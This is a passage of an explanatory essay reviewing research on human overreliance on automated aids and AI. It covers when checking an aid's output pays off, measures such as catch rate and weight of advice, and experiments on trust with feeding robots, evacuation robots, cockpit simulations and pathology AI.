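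In one illustrative case, the AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%, and success matters nearly twice as much to the employer as to the worker. Suppose the worker would find one AI error in five at full effort, and needs 2.5 units of effort to do the task by hand. The worker would gain an expected 0.56 units from a full check but give up 1 unit to do it, and so accepts the AI's output unchecked. The employer would gain 1.31 units from the same check and give up 0.3. The worker has no false beliefs about the AI and makes no error of reasoning, yet the employer does worse than before the worker had the AI.

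Huang and colleagues also show that a tiny difference in the ability to find errors can switch a worker from one way of working to another. The model shows that sensible people can check less than their employer would want. Its settings are illustrative, so we would need empirical data to find out how many real workers are in this position.

Measuring everything in minutes is another simplification. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), which models when a user should stop to confirm an AI agent's work on a task with many steps, also counts only time. It proposes adding money, risk and emotional burden, and making some checks compulsory for high-stakes actions however accurate the system seems. The simple rule also requires a check regardless of apparent accuracy when *L* is so large that checking is worth the time for any plausible estimate of *p*.

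A more basic limitation is that the rule requires someone to know what would count as a wrong output. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, imagine a hiker at a fork in a trail with a storm approaching. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter. The hiker takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and is injured. Checking the distance would not have helped, because the left path was in fact shorter and the hiker needed to think about shelter. Benk and Sokol argue that calibration suits "small-world" problems, where people know the options and possible consequences, and that researchers have stretched it to problems where people are still working out what they want. This is a fair restriction. The rule still applies to invoices, tablets and engine fires, but someone asking an AI assistant whether to change careers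 can't put a useful number on *p*.

### Moray and Inagaki's objection

Looking away from a reliable machine can be sensible, just as skipping a check can be. In their 2000 article *Attention and Complacency*, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki criticized experimenters for inferring complacency from the number of failures people missed. An operator with several displays cannot watch them all at once, so even one who monitors perfectly will miss some failures. Moray and Inagaki argued that to demonstrate complacency, researchers must work out how often an ideal operator would look and show that the real operator looked less often.

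An operator who checks a gauge at the best possible rate can still miss failures. Suppose that each glance takes 2 seconds from other work, that a failure occurs about once an hour, and that each second a failure goes unnoticed adds one second of repair work. An operator who looks every *T* seconds spends 2/*T* of the time on glances. Failures go unnoticed for *T*/2 seconds on average, so the added repairs take a further (1/3600) × (*T*/2) of the time. The total is lowest at *T* = √(2 × 2 × 3600) = 120, or one glance every two minutes. If an experimenter stages a failure that shows on the gauge for only one minute, this operator will miss it half the time.

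One reply to Moray and Inagaki is to compare people who have an aid with people who don't, as Skitka did. The students with the aid missed far more of the unannounced events, so the aid changed how they monitored. This doesn't fully answer Moray and Inagaki, since people with a mostly reliable aid have a reason to look less.

A better method is to choose a task in which the experimenter can calculate how much people should rely on the aid. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) describes such an experiment by Jensen and others. Participants searched images for dangerous vehicles, either by eye or by handing images to an automated aid, and earned credit for speed and accuracy. The experimenters could calculate how many images a participant should hand over from the aid's reliability and the scoring. In one condition, handing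 over 18 counted as too many and 10 as too few.

Researchers have also tried to calculate ideal monitoring for completed experiments. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* does this for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated. People with constant, highly reliable automation divided their attention less efficiently than others, but they became more efficient over time. The paper treats this improvement as inconsistent with complacency. That conclusion seems premature, because Moray and Inagaki's standard concerns the level of monitoring, and an operator can improve steadily while still checking the automation too rarely.

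The model also implies that the best pattern of looking is the same however reliable the automation is, but in the gauge example, four times as many failures would mean looking twice as often. Each answer follows from its assumptions about what operators give up by looking and how much harm failures do. Researchers have to defend a particular set of these assumptions before accusing an operator of looking too little, which makes Moray and Inagaki's demand hard to meet.

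Counting missed failures is still useful. An airline needs to know how many warnings its crews will miss, even if no crew could have done better. Moray and Inagaki object to blaming the crew on the basis of that count alone.

### What happens when checking gets cheaper

If people skip checks partly because checking takes effort, they should accept fewer wrong answers when checking gets easier. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, using five experiments with 731 people recruited online. Earlier experiments had generally found that explaining an AI system's answers did not stop people from accepting the wrong ones. The researchers suspected that checking those explanations took about as much effort as doing the task.

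Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, and a simulated AI suggested one. The suggestions were right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% accuracy of people working alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw an explanation, which highlighted the AI's proposed route on the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so anyone who followed it could find the error. Participants got feedback on their answers during training but not afterward, to keep their opinion of the AI steady.

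The first experiment varied the size of the maze. Without explanations, people accepted more wrong suggestions in 25-by-25 mazes than in 10-by-10 ones. Highlighted routes made no difference in the small mazes, which were easy to solve anyway, but reduced overreliance in 50-by-50 mazes. Vasconcelos and colleagues had also predicted a reduction in the medium mazes but did not find a clear one.

They then made the explanation harder to use by writing the route beside the maze as a list of steps ("left, left, up"). People accepted more wrong answers with the list than with the highlighted route, and the list was no better than having no explanation. In a small exploratory test, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and the 15 people who saw this version accepted no wrong answers. Colouring the error nearly amounts to labelling the answer as wrong, so this is weak evidence about checking,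 but it does show that people don't follow an AI they can plainly see is wrong.

The fourth experiment changed *L* by paying 114 people a bonus of either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct maze. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was larger. The fifth measured how much money 76 people thought the explanations were worth. They put a higher value on explanations that were easier to follow or came with harder mazes.

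We can use the bonuses to test roughly whether the people who skipped checks were making a mistake. One suggestion in five was wrong, so a check that always finds the error is worth 0.2 cents on average when the bonus is 1 cent, and 10 cents when it is 50 cents. The experiments usually paid $4 for 20 minutes, a rate at which 0.2 cents pays for about 0.6 seconds of work and 10 cents pays for 30 seconds. Someone working only for the money therefore had little reason to look at the maze for the smaller bonus. Vasconcelos and colleagues define overreliance as the percentage of wrong suggestions that people accept, so their figures include acceptances that were sensible from the participant's point of view.

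They conclude that overreliance is a strategic choice rather than an inevitable product of human psychology. The experiments support part of this, since people responded to effort and rewards in the expected direction. But people can respond in the right direction and still check too little. Someone who should check 90% of outputs may check 20% for a small reward and 40% for a large one. The results also depend on explanations that always exposed the error. A language model can argue fluently for a wrong answer without showing an error as obvious as a line through a wall.

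### Measuring trust

Trust, checking and acceptance each need their own measure, but researchers often use one as a stand-in for another. In the maze experiments, for example, Vasconcelos and colleagues recorded which answers people accepted and inferred from this how much they had checked.

Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire. Of the 96 papers on trust calibration that Wischnewski and colleagues reviewed, 16 used the same scale, published by Jian and others, and many used a single question of their own. A trust score of 5 out of 7 can't be compared with a reliability of 94%, so most of the papers tested calibration by checking whether people gave higher ratings to more reliable systems. Wischnewski and colleagues note that this only shows people can tell better systems from worse ones. People may still overtrust both kinds of system. A strong correlation between trust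 and reliability doesn't rule out overtrust either, because trust can rise and fall with reliability and still be too high throughout.

Asking people to estimate the AI's chance of success avoids the problem. Kaneko and Yamada (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics with Dynamic SEM in Human-AI Cooperation*, define trust as this estimate, but in one of their experiments they inferred overtrust from behaviour. Forty-nine people, each paid 100 yen, watched video clips that supposedly came from a self-driving car and pressed the space bar when they sensed danger. The researchers counted it as overtrust if the car was driving worse than a human would and the participant did not press the key. A participant who had stopped paying attention would have produced the same data as one who trusted the car completely.

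Ratings and behaviour can also change independently. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) cites a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system improved people's calibration but barely changed their willingness to take its advice.

### Measuring acceptance and checking

The simplest measure of reliance is the agreement rate, or how often the user's final answer matches the aid's. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, note that it doesn't separate people who followed the aid from people who reached the same answer themselves. For example, if a user and an aid are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, and their errors are independent, they will agree 68% of the time even if the user never looks at the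 aid's answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues gave their mazes four exits partly because a person who guesses will match a wrong suggestion 25% of the time with four options, compared with 50% with two.

The switch fraction is the share of cases in which people change their first answer to match the aid's. For numerical answers, the weight of advice measures how far they move toward the aid's answer. Someone who first estimates 100, hears 200 from the aid and settles on 150 has a weight of 0.5. Both measures need a first answer given without the aid. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), for example, people answered 30 reasoning questions before discussing five of them with an assistant. This isolates the assistant's influence, but it also makes people think first, which many users of AI assistants don't do. Switching also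 shows only that the advice had an effect, not how carefully the person checked it, if at all.

All these measures are harder to apply to long conversations, where a user may take the structure of an AI-written report, reject two of its claims and never notice a third. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest comparing drafts to see how much of the AI's text remains, tracking the AI's influence from turn to turn, and recording whether users verify anything.

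Researchers can observe checking more directly by logging which sources people open. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people answering questions with a language model's help could click on its links or search the web. The experiment compared several ways of displaying the model's uncertainty. One display had higher agreement, and a different one reduced checking. One participant explained not checking by saying "I found the AI tool to summarize all key information". That might express trust in the summary, or relief at not having to read the sources.

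Eye tracking can detect checks that need no click, such as a glance at a gauge. It is rare in this field, and Wischnewski and colleagues cite only two papers that used it. A recording shows where someone looked and for how long, but not whether they understood what they saw; for example, the drivers who crashed in Itoh's simulator were looking at the road.

### The catch rate

The most direct measure of whether a person corrects an aid's mistakes is the catch rate:

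catch rate = Pr(user correct | aid wrong).

Overall accuracy can hide a large change in the proportion of the aid's errors that the user corrects. In the invented figures below, an aid handles 1,000 yes-or-no cases and gets 900 right. The same users work with it in their first month and again a year later.

| | First month | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| User correct when the aid is right (900 cases) | 855 | 880 |
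| User correct when the aid is wrong (100 cases) | 50 | 25 |
| Overall accuracy | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Agreement with the aid | 90.5% | 95.5% |
| Catch rate | 50% | 25% |

After a year, the users override the aid less often, so they overturn fewer of its right answers and correct fewer of its wrong ones. These changes cancel out, and overall accuracy stays the same. Performance is no worse if both kinds of error do equal harm, but it is seriously worse if missing one of the aid's errors does more harm, as may be the case when the aid clears patients to go home.

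The catch rate can also mislead on its own. A user who rejected every output would have a catch rate of 100% on yes-or-no questions but would be useless. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore recommends measuring both how well people catch errors and how well they leave correct output alone.

It also matters whether "catching" an error means noticing it or correcting it. Under the definition above, noticing an error but leaving the rating unchanged does not count. In *EduPanel* (2026), which tested an AI system for judging teaching videos, experts reviewed outputs that included planted errors. They expressed disagreement with 44% of the errors and 10% of the correct outputs, but they revised only 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong, hardly more than the 17% where it was right.

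A low catch rate doesn't show how much the aid contributed to the mistakes, because some questions are hard and a user may miss an error even after checking carefully. Researchers also need to measure how people do on the same questions without the aid, as Skitka did, and to confirm that the aid was wrong. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes a question that asked raters which of two chatbot replies was better. Three unassisted raters matched the original user's preference, and three assisted raters did not. The raters had not seen the earlier conversation, so the mismatch can't prove that the assisted raters reasoned badly.

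Reliable aids make the catch rate hard to estimate. An aid with a 2% error rate makes about 20 errors in 1,000 outputs. If a user catches ten of them, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 30% to 70%. Experimenters can plant more errors, but this raises *p*, and a user who notices will have good reason to check more than usual. (Rare errors may also be harder to spot, a problem that inspectors know well.)

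### Telling trust from effort

Even a precise catch rate doesn't explain why someone skipped a check. In the invoice example, a check takes 5 minutes and saves 7. Three clerks skip it. The first thinks the aid is wrong only 1% of the time. The second knows the true rate but finds checking so tedious that 5 minutes of it feels like 8. The third also knows the rate, but would have to do only 300 of the 500 minutes of repair work, so a check saves this clerk 4.2 minutes. Only the first overtrusts the aid, yet all three have the same agreement rate, click log and catch rate.

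Telling the clerks that 2% of the outputs are wrong would change only the first clerk's behaviour. Shortening the check to 3 minutes would persuade all three to check, including the one whose problem was overtrust. So when people accept fewer errors because checking has become easier, as they did in the mazes, this doesn't show that effort rather than trust had kept them from checking. An experiment separates the two better if it corrects people's beliefs about the error rate without changing the effort of checking, provided that it also asks for their estimates of that rate before and after.

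Even then, a failure to change behaviour would be hard to interpret. If the first clerk's estimate rose from 1% to 1.3%, the clerk would be better calibrated but would still skip the check, because 1.3% is below the 1.43% at which checking becomes worthwhile.

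## How trust grows beyond the evidence for it

The clerk who thinks the product misreads only 1% of invoices may have based that figure on its reputation or on a few months without trouble. Either can leave a user more confident than the evidence justifies.

People often trust an aid before they have any experience with it. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies with university students, who at first considered an automated decision aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. That explanation increased trust and reliance, even when the aid didn't deserve them.

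*Human-Aligned AI Must Counter Overtrust* (2025) argues that people overtrust AI by default. But *Type of automation failure* (2004), a thesis on how different kinds of error affect users, confirmed earlier findings that people often underestimate an aid's reliability, as Skitka's students did. Both can be true if people expect too much of an aid until they see it fail, and too little afterwards. Many users of a good aid go a long time without seeing it fail.

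### The cat-feeding robot

To study such a period, Ullrich and colleagues asked 110 people, mostly students, to imagine going on safari for 28 days and leaving a cat at home with a feeding robot. Each day, participants chose between a jungle trip, which came with an enjoyable video, and a boring drive to another village to check whether the robot had fed the cat. The cat could survive two and a half days without food, so relatives could still save it if the participant called them after the second missed meal. The robot worked perfectly for three weeks, then failed on three consecutive days in the fourth.

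On a scale from 0 to 10, average trust was 5.0 before the trip, 7.2 after a week and 7.8 after three weeks. Control calls fell from 3.2 in the first week to 2.3 in the third. In the fourth week, trust dropped to 3.4 and calls rose to 2.6, but 64 of the 110 cats died.

Checking every other day, or 3.5 times a week, would have guaranteed the cat's survival, because the robot could not have missed two meals in a row without the participant finding out. Participants came close to this rate in the first week but fell well short of it by the third. Although the robot performed perfectly for those three weeks, participants saw the feeding results only on days when they checked, so the average participant had confirmed about eight of the 21 feedings.

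Before the trip, participants had watched the robot either prepare a meal successfully or botch it, and had read either enthusiastic or disappointed customer reviews. The demonstration made a large difference to trust at the start, 6.5 against 3.5, but after a week the gap was down to 7.6 against 6.8. The reviews made a smaller difference, 5.3 against 4.7, which had disappeared by the end of the first week. Neither had a statistically significant effect on the number of calls or on how many cats died. (The death rate was 64% after a good demonstration and 52% after a bad one. With only 110 participants, the experiment can't rule out a real difference of that size.)

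No real cat was at risk, and Ullrich and colleagues acknowledge that one could call the design unfair, since anyone might trust a machine that had worked so many times. That objection holds only if three weeks without a failure are strong evidence that the machine is reliable.

### What a clean record proves

We can work out how strong the evidence is. If an aid gets each output wrong with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, the chance of *n* outputs without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* for which this chance is only 5%:

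*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

The bound is still about 14% after 20 outputs without an error, and about 3% after 100. An aid that is wrong one time in twenty has a 36% chance of producing 20 correct outputs in a row, so such a run does little to distinguish it from a perfect aid. For the eight feedings that the average participant confirmed, the bound is 31%.

If a user starts out considering every error rate equally likely, their best guess after *n* good outputs should be 1/(*n* + 2) rather than the bound. After 20 good outputs, that is about 4.5%. A user who also has good test results from the manufacturer can reasonably expect a lower rate, but the record alone doesn't justify treating the error rate as zero.

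For the invoice clerk, checking was worthwhile if more than 1.43% of outputs were wrong. To rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence, the clerk would need 209 outputs known to be right. Because the clerk's checks catch only 70% of errors, the clerk would instead need to check 299 invoices without finding an error, and unchecked invoices don't count toward that total.

The formula also assumes that future cases resemble past ones, but hardly any of the pharmacist's hundred or so tablets were white. Suppose three were small, round and white, and someone confirmed all three answers. The upper bound on the error rate for that kind of tablet would be 63%, and a system that got 20% of them wrong would still have about an even chance of getting all three right.

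Ullrich and colleagues suggest that overtrust usually develops through a system's success in ordinary conditions. Designers build the system for those conditions, and users mostly meet them, so it nearly always works. Users' growing trust then makes a failure more likely, because it eventually leads them to use the system in harder conditions, such as when a driver turns on an autopilot on a winding mountain road.

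### When users see an error

Trust falls faster after an error than it rises after a success. In the image-recognition experiment in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, 75 people completed 40 trials with an aid that was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, and rated their trust from 0 to 100 after each one. On average, a correct recommendation raised trust by 1.2 to 1.9 points, depending on whether the person's own answers were right, and a wrong one lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0.

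One error therefore lowered trust by about as much as three successes raised it. But an aid that is 90% reliable has nine successes for every error, so trust in it can still rise. By the end, average trust in the three aids was 57, 74 and 82, from least to most reliable. These ratings aren't probabilities, but they don't suggest that participants trusted the aids too much. Participants had an advantage over most users because they learned the right answer after every trial.

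Even when people revise their opinion of an aid, their behaviour may not change to match. In *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021) showed 42 students videos of a partly automated car in situations where a driver might need to take over. Half of the students first saw ten successes, and the other half saw ten failures. Both groups then watched 20 more videos in which the car's accuracy was set at 95%, 80% or 70%.

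The students' trust ratings came to reflect the car's current accuracy by about the second video for those who had begun with successes, and by about the fourth for those who had begun with failures. But their decisions about taking over still depended on the first ten videos and showed no clear effect of current accuracy. Students who had begun with successes agreed more often with what the car went on to do and were less likely to change their minds after seeing it.

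The agreement measure needs careful interpretation because the car usually succeeded, so a student who never wanted to take over would have agreed with it in most videos without judging any of them. The result is roughly the reverse of the cat experiment, where the demonstration affected people's ratings but had no detectable effect on what they did. The results may differ because one video clip and ten consecutive experiences are very different kinds of first impression. Both experiments suggest that asking people how much they trust an aid is a poor way to find out whether they have got over their first impression of it.

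### Following a robot that got lost

The best-known experiment on trust after a failure found no loss of reliance. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Robinette, Li and colleagues had people meet a robot during a routine task and then choose whether to follow it in a simulated emergency. *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), Georgia Tech's account of the research, describes the procedure. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", controlled by a hidden researcher, led each volunteer to a conference room to complete a survey. With some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, which was pointing to an exit at the back of the building rather than the marked doorway they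 had come in by.

All 26 volunteers in the main experiment followed the robot, including the 13 who had seen it get lost. The researchers then tested 16 more people with more obvious failures. Sometimes the robot stopped moving and an experimenter told the volunteer that it had broken down. Other times it directed people during the emergency towards a dark room blocked by furniture. According to Georgia Tech, people questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself, and some followed it even then. Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018) report in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* that 27 of the 29 people who had seen some kind of failure followed the robot or stayed beside it.

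The researchers suggested that the robot had become an "authority figure" that people were more likely to trust under the time pressure of an emergency. Time pressure alone does not explain the result. In an earlier online experiment, participants had 30 seconds to get a character out of a maze before it died, and their willingness to follow the robot fell by 50% after it had guided them badly once. But a countdown on a screen is much less frightening than smoke, and Wagner and colleagues suggest that stress may make people focus on the most obvious route and ignore the others. Few of the volunteers noticed the exit sign, so most may have seen no alternative that would give them a reason to consider the robot's record.

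Disbelief in the danger may not explain why the volunteers followed the robot. Wagner, in *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, notes that they gave the emergency low scores for realism, and that several dismissed the risk as part of the experiment. But volunteers followed the robot whether or not they found the emergency realistic. The online participants, who were in no danger, were much less willing to follow a robot that had failed. However, they had a clear goal, to save the character, whereas a volunteer who realized the emergency was staged might have assumed that the task was to do what the robot indicated.

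People who comply with a robot may be deferring to it or to the experimenters, and people can defer without trusting. Wagner and colleagues describe a study in which a robot asked students to let it into a locked dormitory. Fifteen of them thought it might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of those let it in anyway.

It is also unclear how bad the robot's advice was. The familiar route was full of smoke, so heading for another exit was not obviously foolish. The robot had earlier got lost on the way to a conference room, but that is only weak evidence that it would point to the wrong exit. Most volunteers noticed this mistake but may not have thought it mattered. Of those asked about trust, 81% said following the robot meant they trusted it. They were asked afterwards, and Wagner and colleagues suspect they inferred their answer from what they had done.

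Deference and narrowed attention fit the results better than high trust does, although the experiment can't separate the two. It does show that a visible failure need not reduce reliance. *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023) reports an experiment with 112 people in which a smoke alarm went off without warning and a robot offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit. About 95% followed it. If people are this ready to follow a robot, they could lose much of their trust in it and still follow it.

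### Why feedback misleads

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its outcome rather than by how good it was at the time. Participants in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* judged the aid this way. When they had picked the right image themselves, a wrong recommendation lowered their trust by an average of 5.0 points if they followed it and 3.7 if they didn't.

The difference is small, and these participants could always tell that the aid had been wrong. At work, people often find out about an error only if it causes trouble. *Type of automation failure* found that false alarms reduced trust significantly more than misses did. One likely reason is that a false alarm interrupts people, while a miss may go unnoticed.

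Checking only some outputs makes an aid look better than it is. Suppose the clerk processes 1,000 invoices, of which 20 are wrong, and checks a random 100. On average, two of the errors will be among those 100, and the clerk will find 1.4 of them, since checks catch 70% of errors. If the clerk concludes that the aid makes "one or two mistakes in a thousand", that underestimates the error rate by a factor of about 14. Even if the clerk correctly divides by the 100 invoices checked, the estimate is 1.4%, just under the 1.43% at which checking becomes worthwhile. The clerk may then stop checking and learn of errors only through complaints.

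An aid can also mislead people by confirming their mistakes. *Exploring Trust and Performance in Human-Automation Interaction* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2023) calls this incorrect reassurance. In its example, a pharmacist fills a bottle with the wrong drug, and an AI scanner misidentifies the contents as the prescribed drug.

To test this, they gave 35 students 60 puzzles, each asking them to find a rotated version of a three-dimensional object among five images. After a student chose an image, an AI system identified the object in it, and the student decided whether the choice was right. In some trials, the student chose the wrong image and the AI misidentified the object in it. Students in these trials correctly rejected their choice 63% of the time when the AI named an object they weren't looking for, but only 24% of the time when it named the one they were looking for. They also decided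 faster in the latter case, in 3.3 seconds rather than 4.8.

It was not unreasonable for students to rely on the false confirmation, because the AI's confirmations were usually right. In this experiment, the AI agreed with 80% of right choices and 10% of wrong ones. A student who chose correctly half the time should therefore have been 89% sure of an answer that the AI confirmed.

Trust fell by 7.0 points on average after a false confirmation, compared with 0.8 after the other kind of misidentification, but the students had seen the correct answer by then. The pharmacist in the example sees only that the scanner agrees and will probably count this as another success for the scanner, so a false confirmation can increase trust in the aid even though the aid has failed.

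### Cues that raise trust without showing accuracy

People also trust systems without any record of their performance. Lee and See distinguish three ways people form trust: they analyse evidence about a system, compare it with something familiar, or respond to how they feel about it. Comparison and feeling are quick, but they can depend on features that have little to do with accuracy.

A feature of an answer is evidence of accuracy only if it appears more often in right answers than in wrong ones. If an AI assistant is right 80% of the time and sounds confident in 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones, a confident answer has an 81% chance of being right (0.76/(0.76 + 0.18)), barely above the 80% for all its answers. A hedged answer has a 67% chance. If the assistant sounded confident in only 30% of its wrong answers, a confident answer would have a 93% chance of being right.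 A user can't tell these two assistants apart by reading a single answer.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* found that the way an assistant expresses doubt can also affect how much people check its answers. A designer who measures only how often people agree with the assistant could therefore miss that a display discourages them from looking at the sources.

An explanation can persuade people even when it gives them no useful information. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2020), Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues put people in a simulated emergency where a robot directed them one way and a crowd of animated characters went another. People were more likely to follow the robot when it gave an explanation, even an uninformative one.

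Apologies and promises can have a similar effect after a failure. In the online evacuation experiments that Wagner describes, a robot that had taken a roundabout route displayed messages such as "I promise to be a better guide next time." These could restore trust if they were well timed. In one comparison, about 23% of people trusted the robot when the message came straight after the mistake, and 70% did when it came during the emergency, as they were deciding where to go. The promise contained no evidence that anyone had fixed the fault. Another message, "The other exit is blocked," gave a reason to follow the robot that would have been useful if true.

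Names and marketing can suggest abilities that a product lacks. Ullrich and colleagues describe a Tesla driver in China who hit a parked car while not concentrating on the traffic. Tesla's promotion had led the driver to believe that the car could drive itself, but it was only partially automated. Other customers said that salespeople had taken their hands off the wheel while demonstrating the car. Ullrich and colleagues also report concerns that the name "Autopilot" encouraged drivers to think they didn't need to supervise the system.

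People can also come to judge a machine as they would a person when it seems human. Aroyo and colleagues observe that people trust human-like robots in a way they don't trust a robot arm in a car factory. Ullrich and colleagues suggest that people carry over habits from dealing with one another, such as assuming that someone who is good at one thing will manage something similar. This is often sensible with people, since a good tennis player can probably pick up badminton, but software may fail at a task that seems just as similar to one it does well. Fluent writing can mislead people in the same way, because a person who writes clearly about a subject has usually learned something about it, while a language model can write just as clearly when it is wrong.

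As one remedy, Ullrich and colleagues consider giving conversational systems small flaws, such as imperfect grammar, to remind people that the technology is fallible. This might lower trust, but it would do so for right and wrong answers alike unless the grammar got worse when the answers did.

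## Why people stop checking: attention, effort and shared responsibility

People can stop checking an aid's output without trusting the aid any more than before. They may be busy with something else, or assume that a colleague is checking. People who do check can still miss errors.

A check can fail at four points. Suppose the aid has misread the total on an invoice, but the paperwork shows the correct one. The clerk may never start the check, or may compare only the date and the supplier's name. The clerk may look at the printed total but, expecting it to match, not notice that it doesn't. Or the clerk may notice the difference and enter the aid's figure anyway, assuming that the scan is smudged.

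To catch an error in an invoice total, the clerk has to complete four steps. Suppose the clerk starts a check on 80% of the wrong invoices, reaches the total in 90% of those checks, notices the error in 90% of those cases, and then acts on it 95% of the time. The clerk would catch 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 62%, of the errors. A rule that made the clerk start a check on every invoice would raise that only to about 77%. An auditor who sees only the errors that got through can't tell how much such a rule would help.

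### Checks that never start

Having other work to do can be enough to stop people watching an aid. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed high or low throughout for some participants and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

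When people had to steer and manage fuel while monitoring the automation, those whose automation had constant reliability were catching far fewer of its failures after about 20 minutes than those whose automation varied in reliability. When monitoring was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied. So they could spot the failures, but missed more of them when other tasks also needed their attention.

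The constant condition included automation that performed poorly throughout. This suggests that people may stop watching an aid because it is predictable, even if it isn't good.

Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found similar evidence in an experiment published in 1999. Students with an aid missed far more of the events it failed to announce than students without one. Skitka counted any button press as noticing an event, so the misses do not include students who saw it and pressed the wrong button. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) treated the gap between the two groups as a cause for alarm about modern cockpit design.

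Students who had stopped watching the gauges didn't steer significantly better than the others, though one might expect them to, and they found the tasks just as hard. They also reported trying just as hard, but the questions were about steering well and responding quickly, which a student could do while waiting for the aid to announce the next event.

### Looking without seeing

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) made people click on the evidence, which gave a better indication of where they were looking than missed events do. They trained 56 engineering students to supervise a space capsule's simulated life-support system. When something broke, a student had to identify the cause and order the right repair. Fourteen students worked without help, and 42 had an aid that named the cause. The researchers told these 42 that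 the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check its diagnoses.

To check a diagnosis, a student had to open particular tank levels, flow readings or graphs, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. The researchers had worked out in advance which readings were necessary to confirm each diagnosis. They could then check which of them each student opened, so they had the kind of standard that Moray and Inagaki had asked for.

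While the aid's diagnoses were correct, the students using it opened an average of 93.5% of the necessary readings. Over time they opened fewer of the relevant but non-essential readings, which is a sensible way to save effort. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 students accepted it. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

Seven of the 18 had not opened all the readings they needed. The other 11 had opened them all, including the evidence that contradicted the aid, and still ordered the wrong repair.

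The click log can't show whether those 11 failed to take in the readings or understood them and sided with the aid. The timing gives a clue. Students who accepted the wrong diagnosis spent about as long on each reading as they had when the aid was right, while those who rejected it spent longer. Someone who had noticed a contradiction and was weighing it up would probably have slowed down, so the normal pace suggests that many of the 11 were going through the motions. (The extra time doesn't show that looking longer helps people find errors. Students may have looked longer because they had already noticed that something was wrong.)

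After a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues concluded that commission errors can arise from incomplete checking, from discounting contrary information, and from a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect. The share of errors from each cause seems to vary. In earlier studies with the same simulation, between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and most of those who followed it had not checked it fully. The 2012 experiment recorded only 18 errors, too few to safely conclude that looking without seeing is the more common problem.

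Experienced professionals may also give unreliable accounts of their own checking. In a 1998 experiment, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of aircraft with electronic cockpit displays fly simulated flights in which they could make both omission and commission errors. When the pilots later explained their decisions, they were likely to "remember" cues they would have expected but that had not been present. For example, a pilot who had acted on a false fire warning might recall other signs of a fire.

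These memories make it risky to rely on people's own accounts of whether they checked. They don't prove that the pilots misread their instruments at the time, because the memories formed at some point between the event and the interview. Jovchevski and colleagues note that the more experienced pilots in this experiment were more prone to omission errors. Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors.

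### Overriding the evidence

It is harder to show that someone understood the evidence and followed the aid anyway. Jovchevski and colleagues call this strong automation bias and cite a 2025 experiment by Rosbach and others as an example. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, with and without advice from an AI system. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with advice, the expert abandoned an independent assessment for an AI recommendation that contradicted it. Switching improved the estimate 29 times and replaced a correct evaluation with a wrong one 38 times. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent.

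Jovchevski and colleagues argue that whether trust is calibrated depends on what the system can do, not on how confident users are in themselves. This is their reply to the objection that these experts may have been sensibly deferring to a system they thought was better than they were. They imagine a loan officer who is unsure about an applicant with an irregular income. The officer knows that the AI system was trained on too few people with that kind of income, but accepts its "high risk" label because the system has usually been right. The officer's lack of confidence doesn't excuse accepting the label, because the officer had a specific reason to doubt it.

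The reply works for the loan officer but not obviously for the pathologists, who had no such specific reason. If an AI system is a little more accurate than an expert, the expert should usually accept its answer when they disagree, even though this will sometimes mean giving up a right answer. A split of 38 to 29 is close enough to even that chance could explain it, so it doesn't show that the experts would have done better to keep their own estimates.

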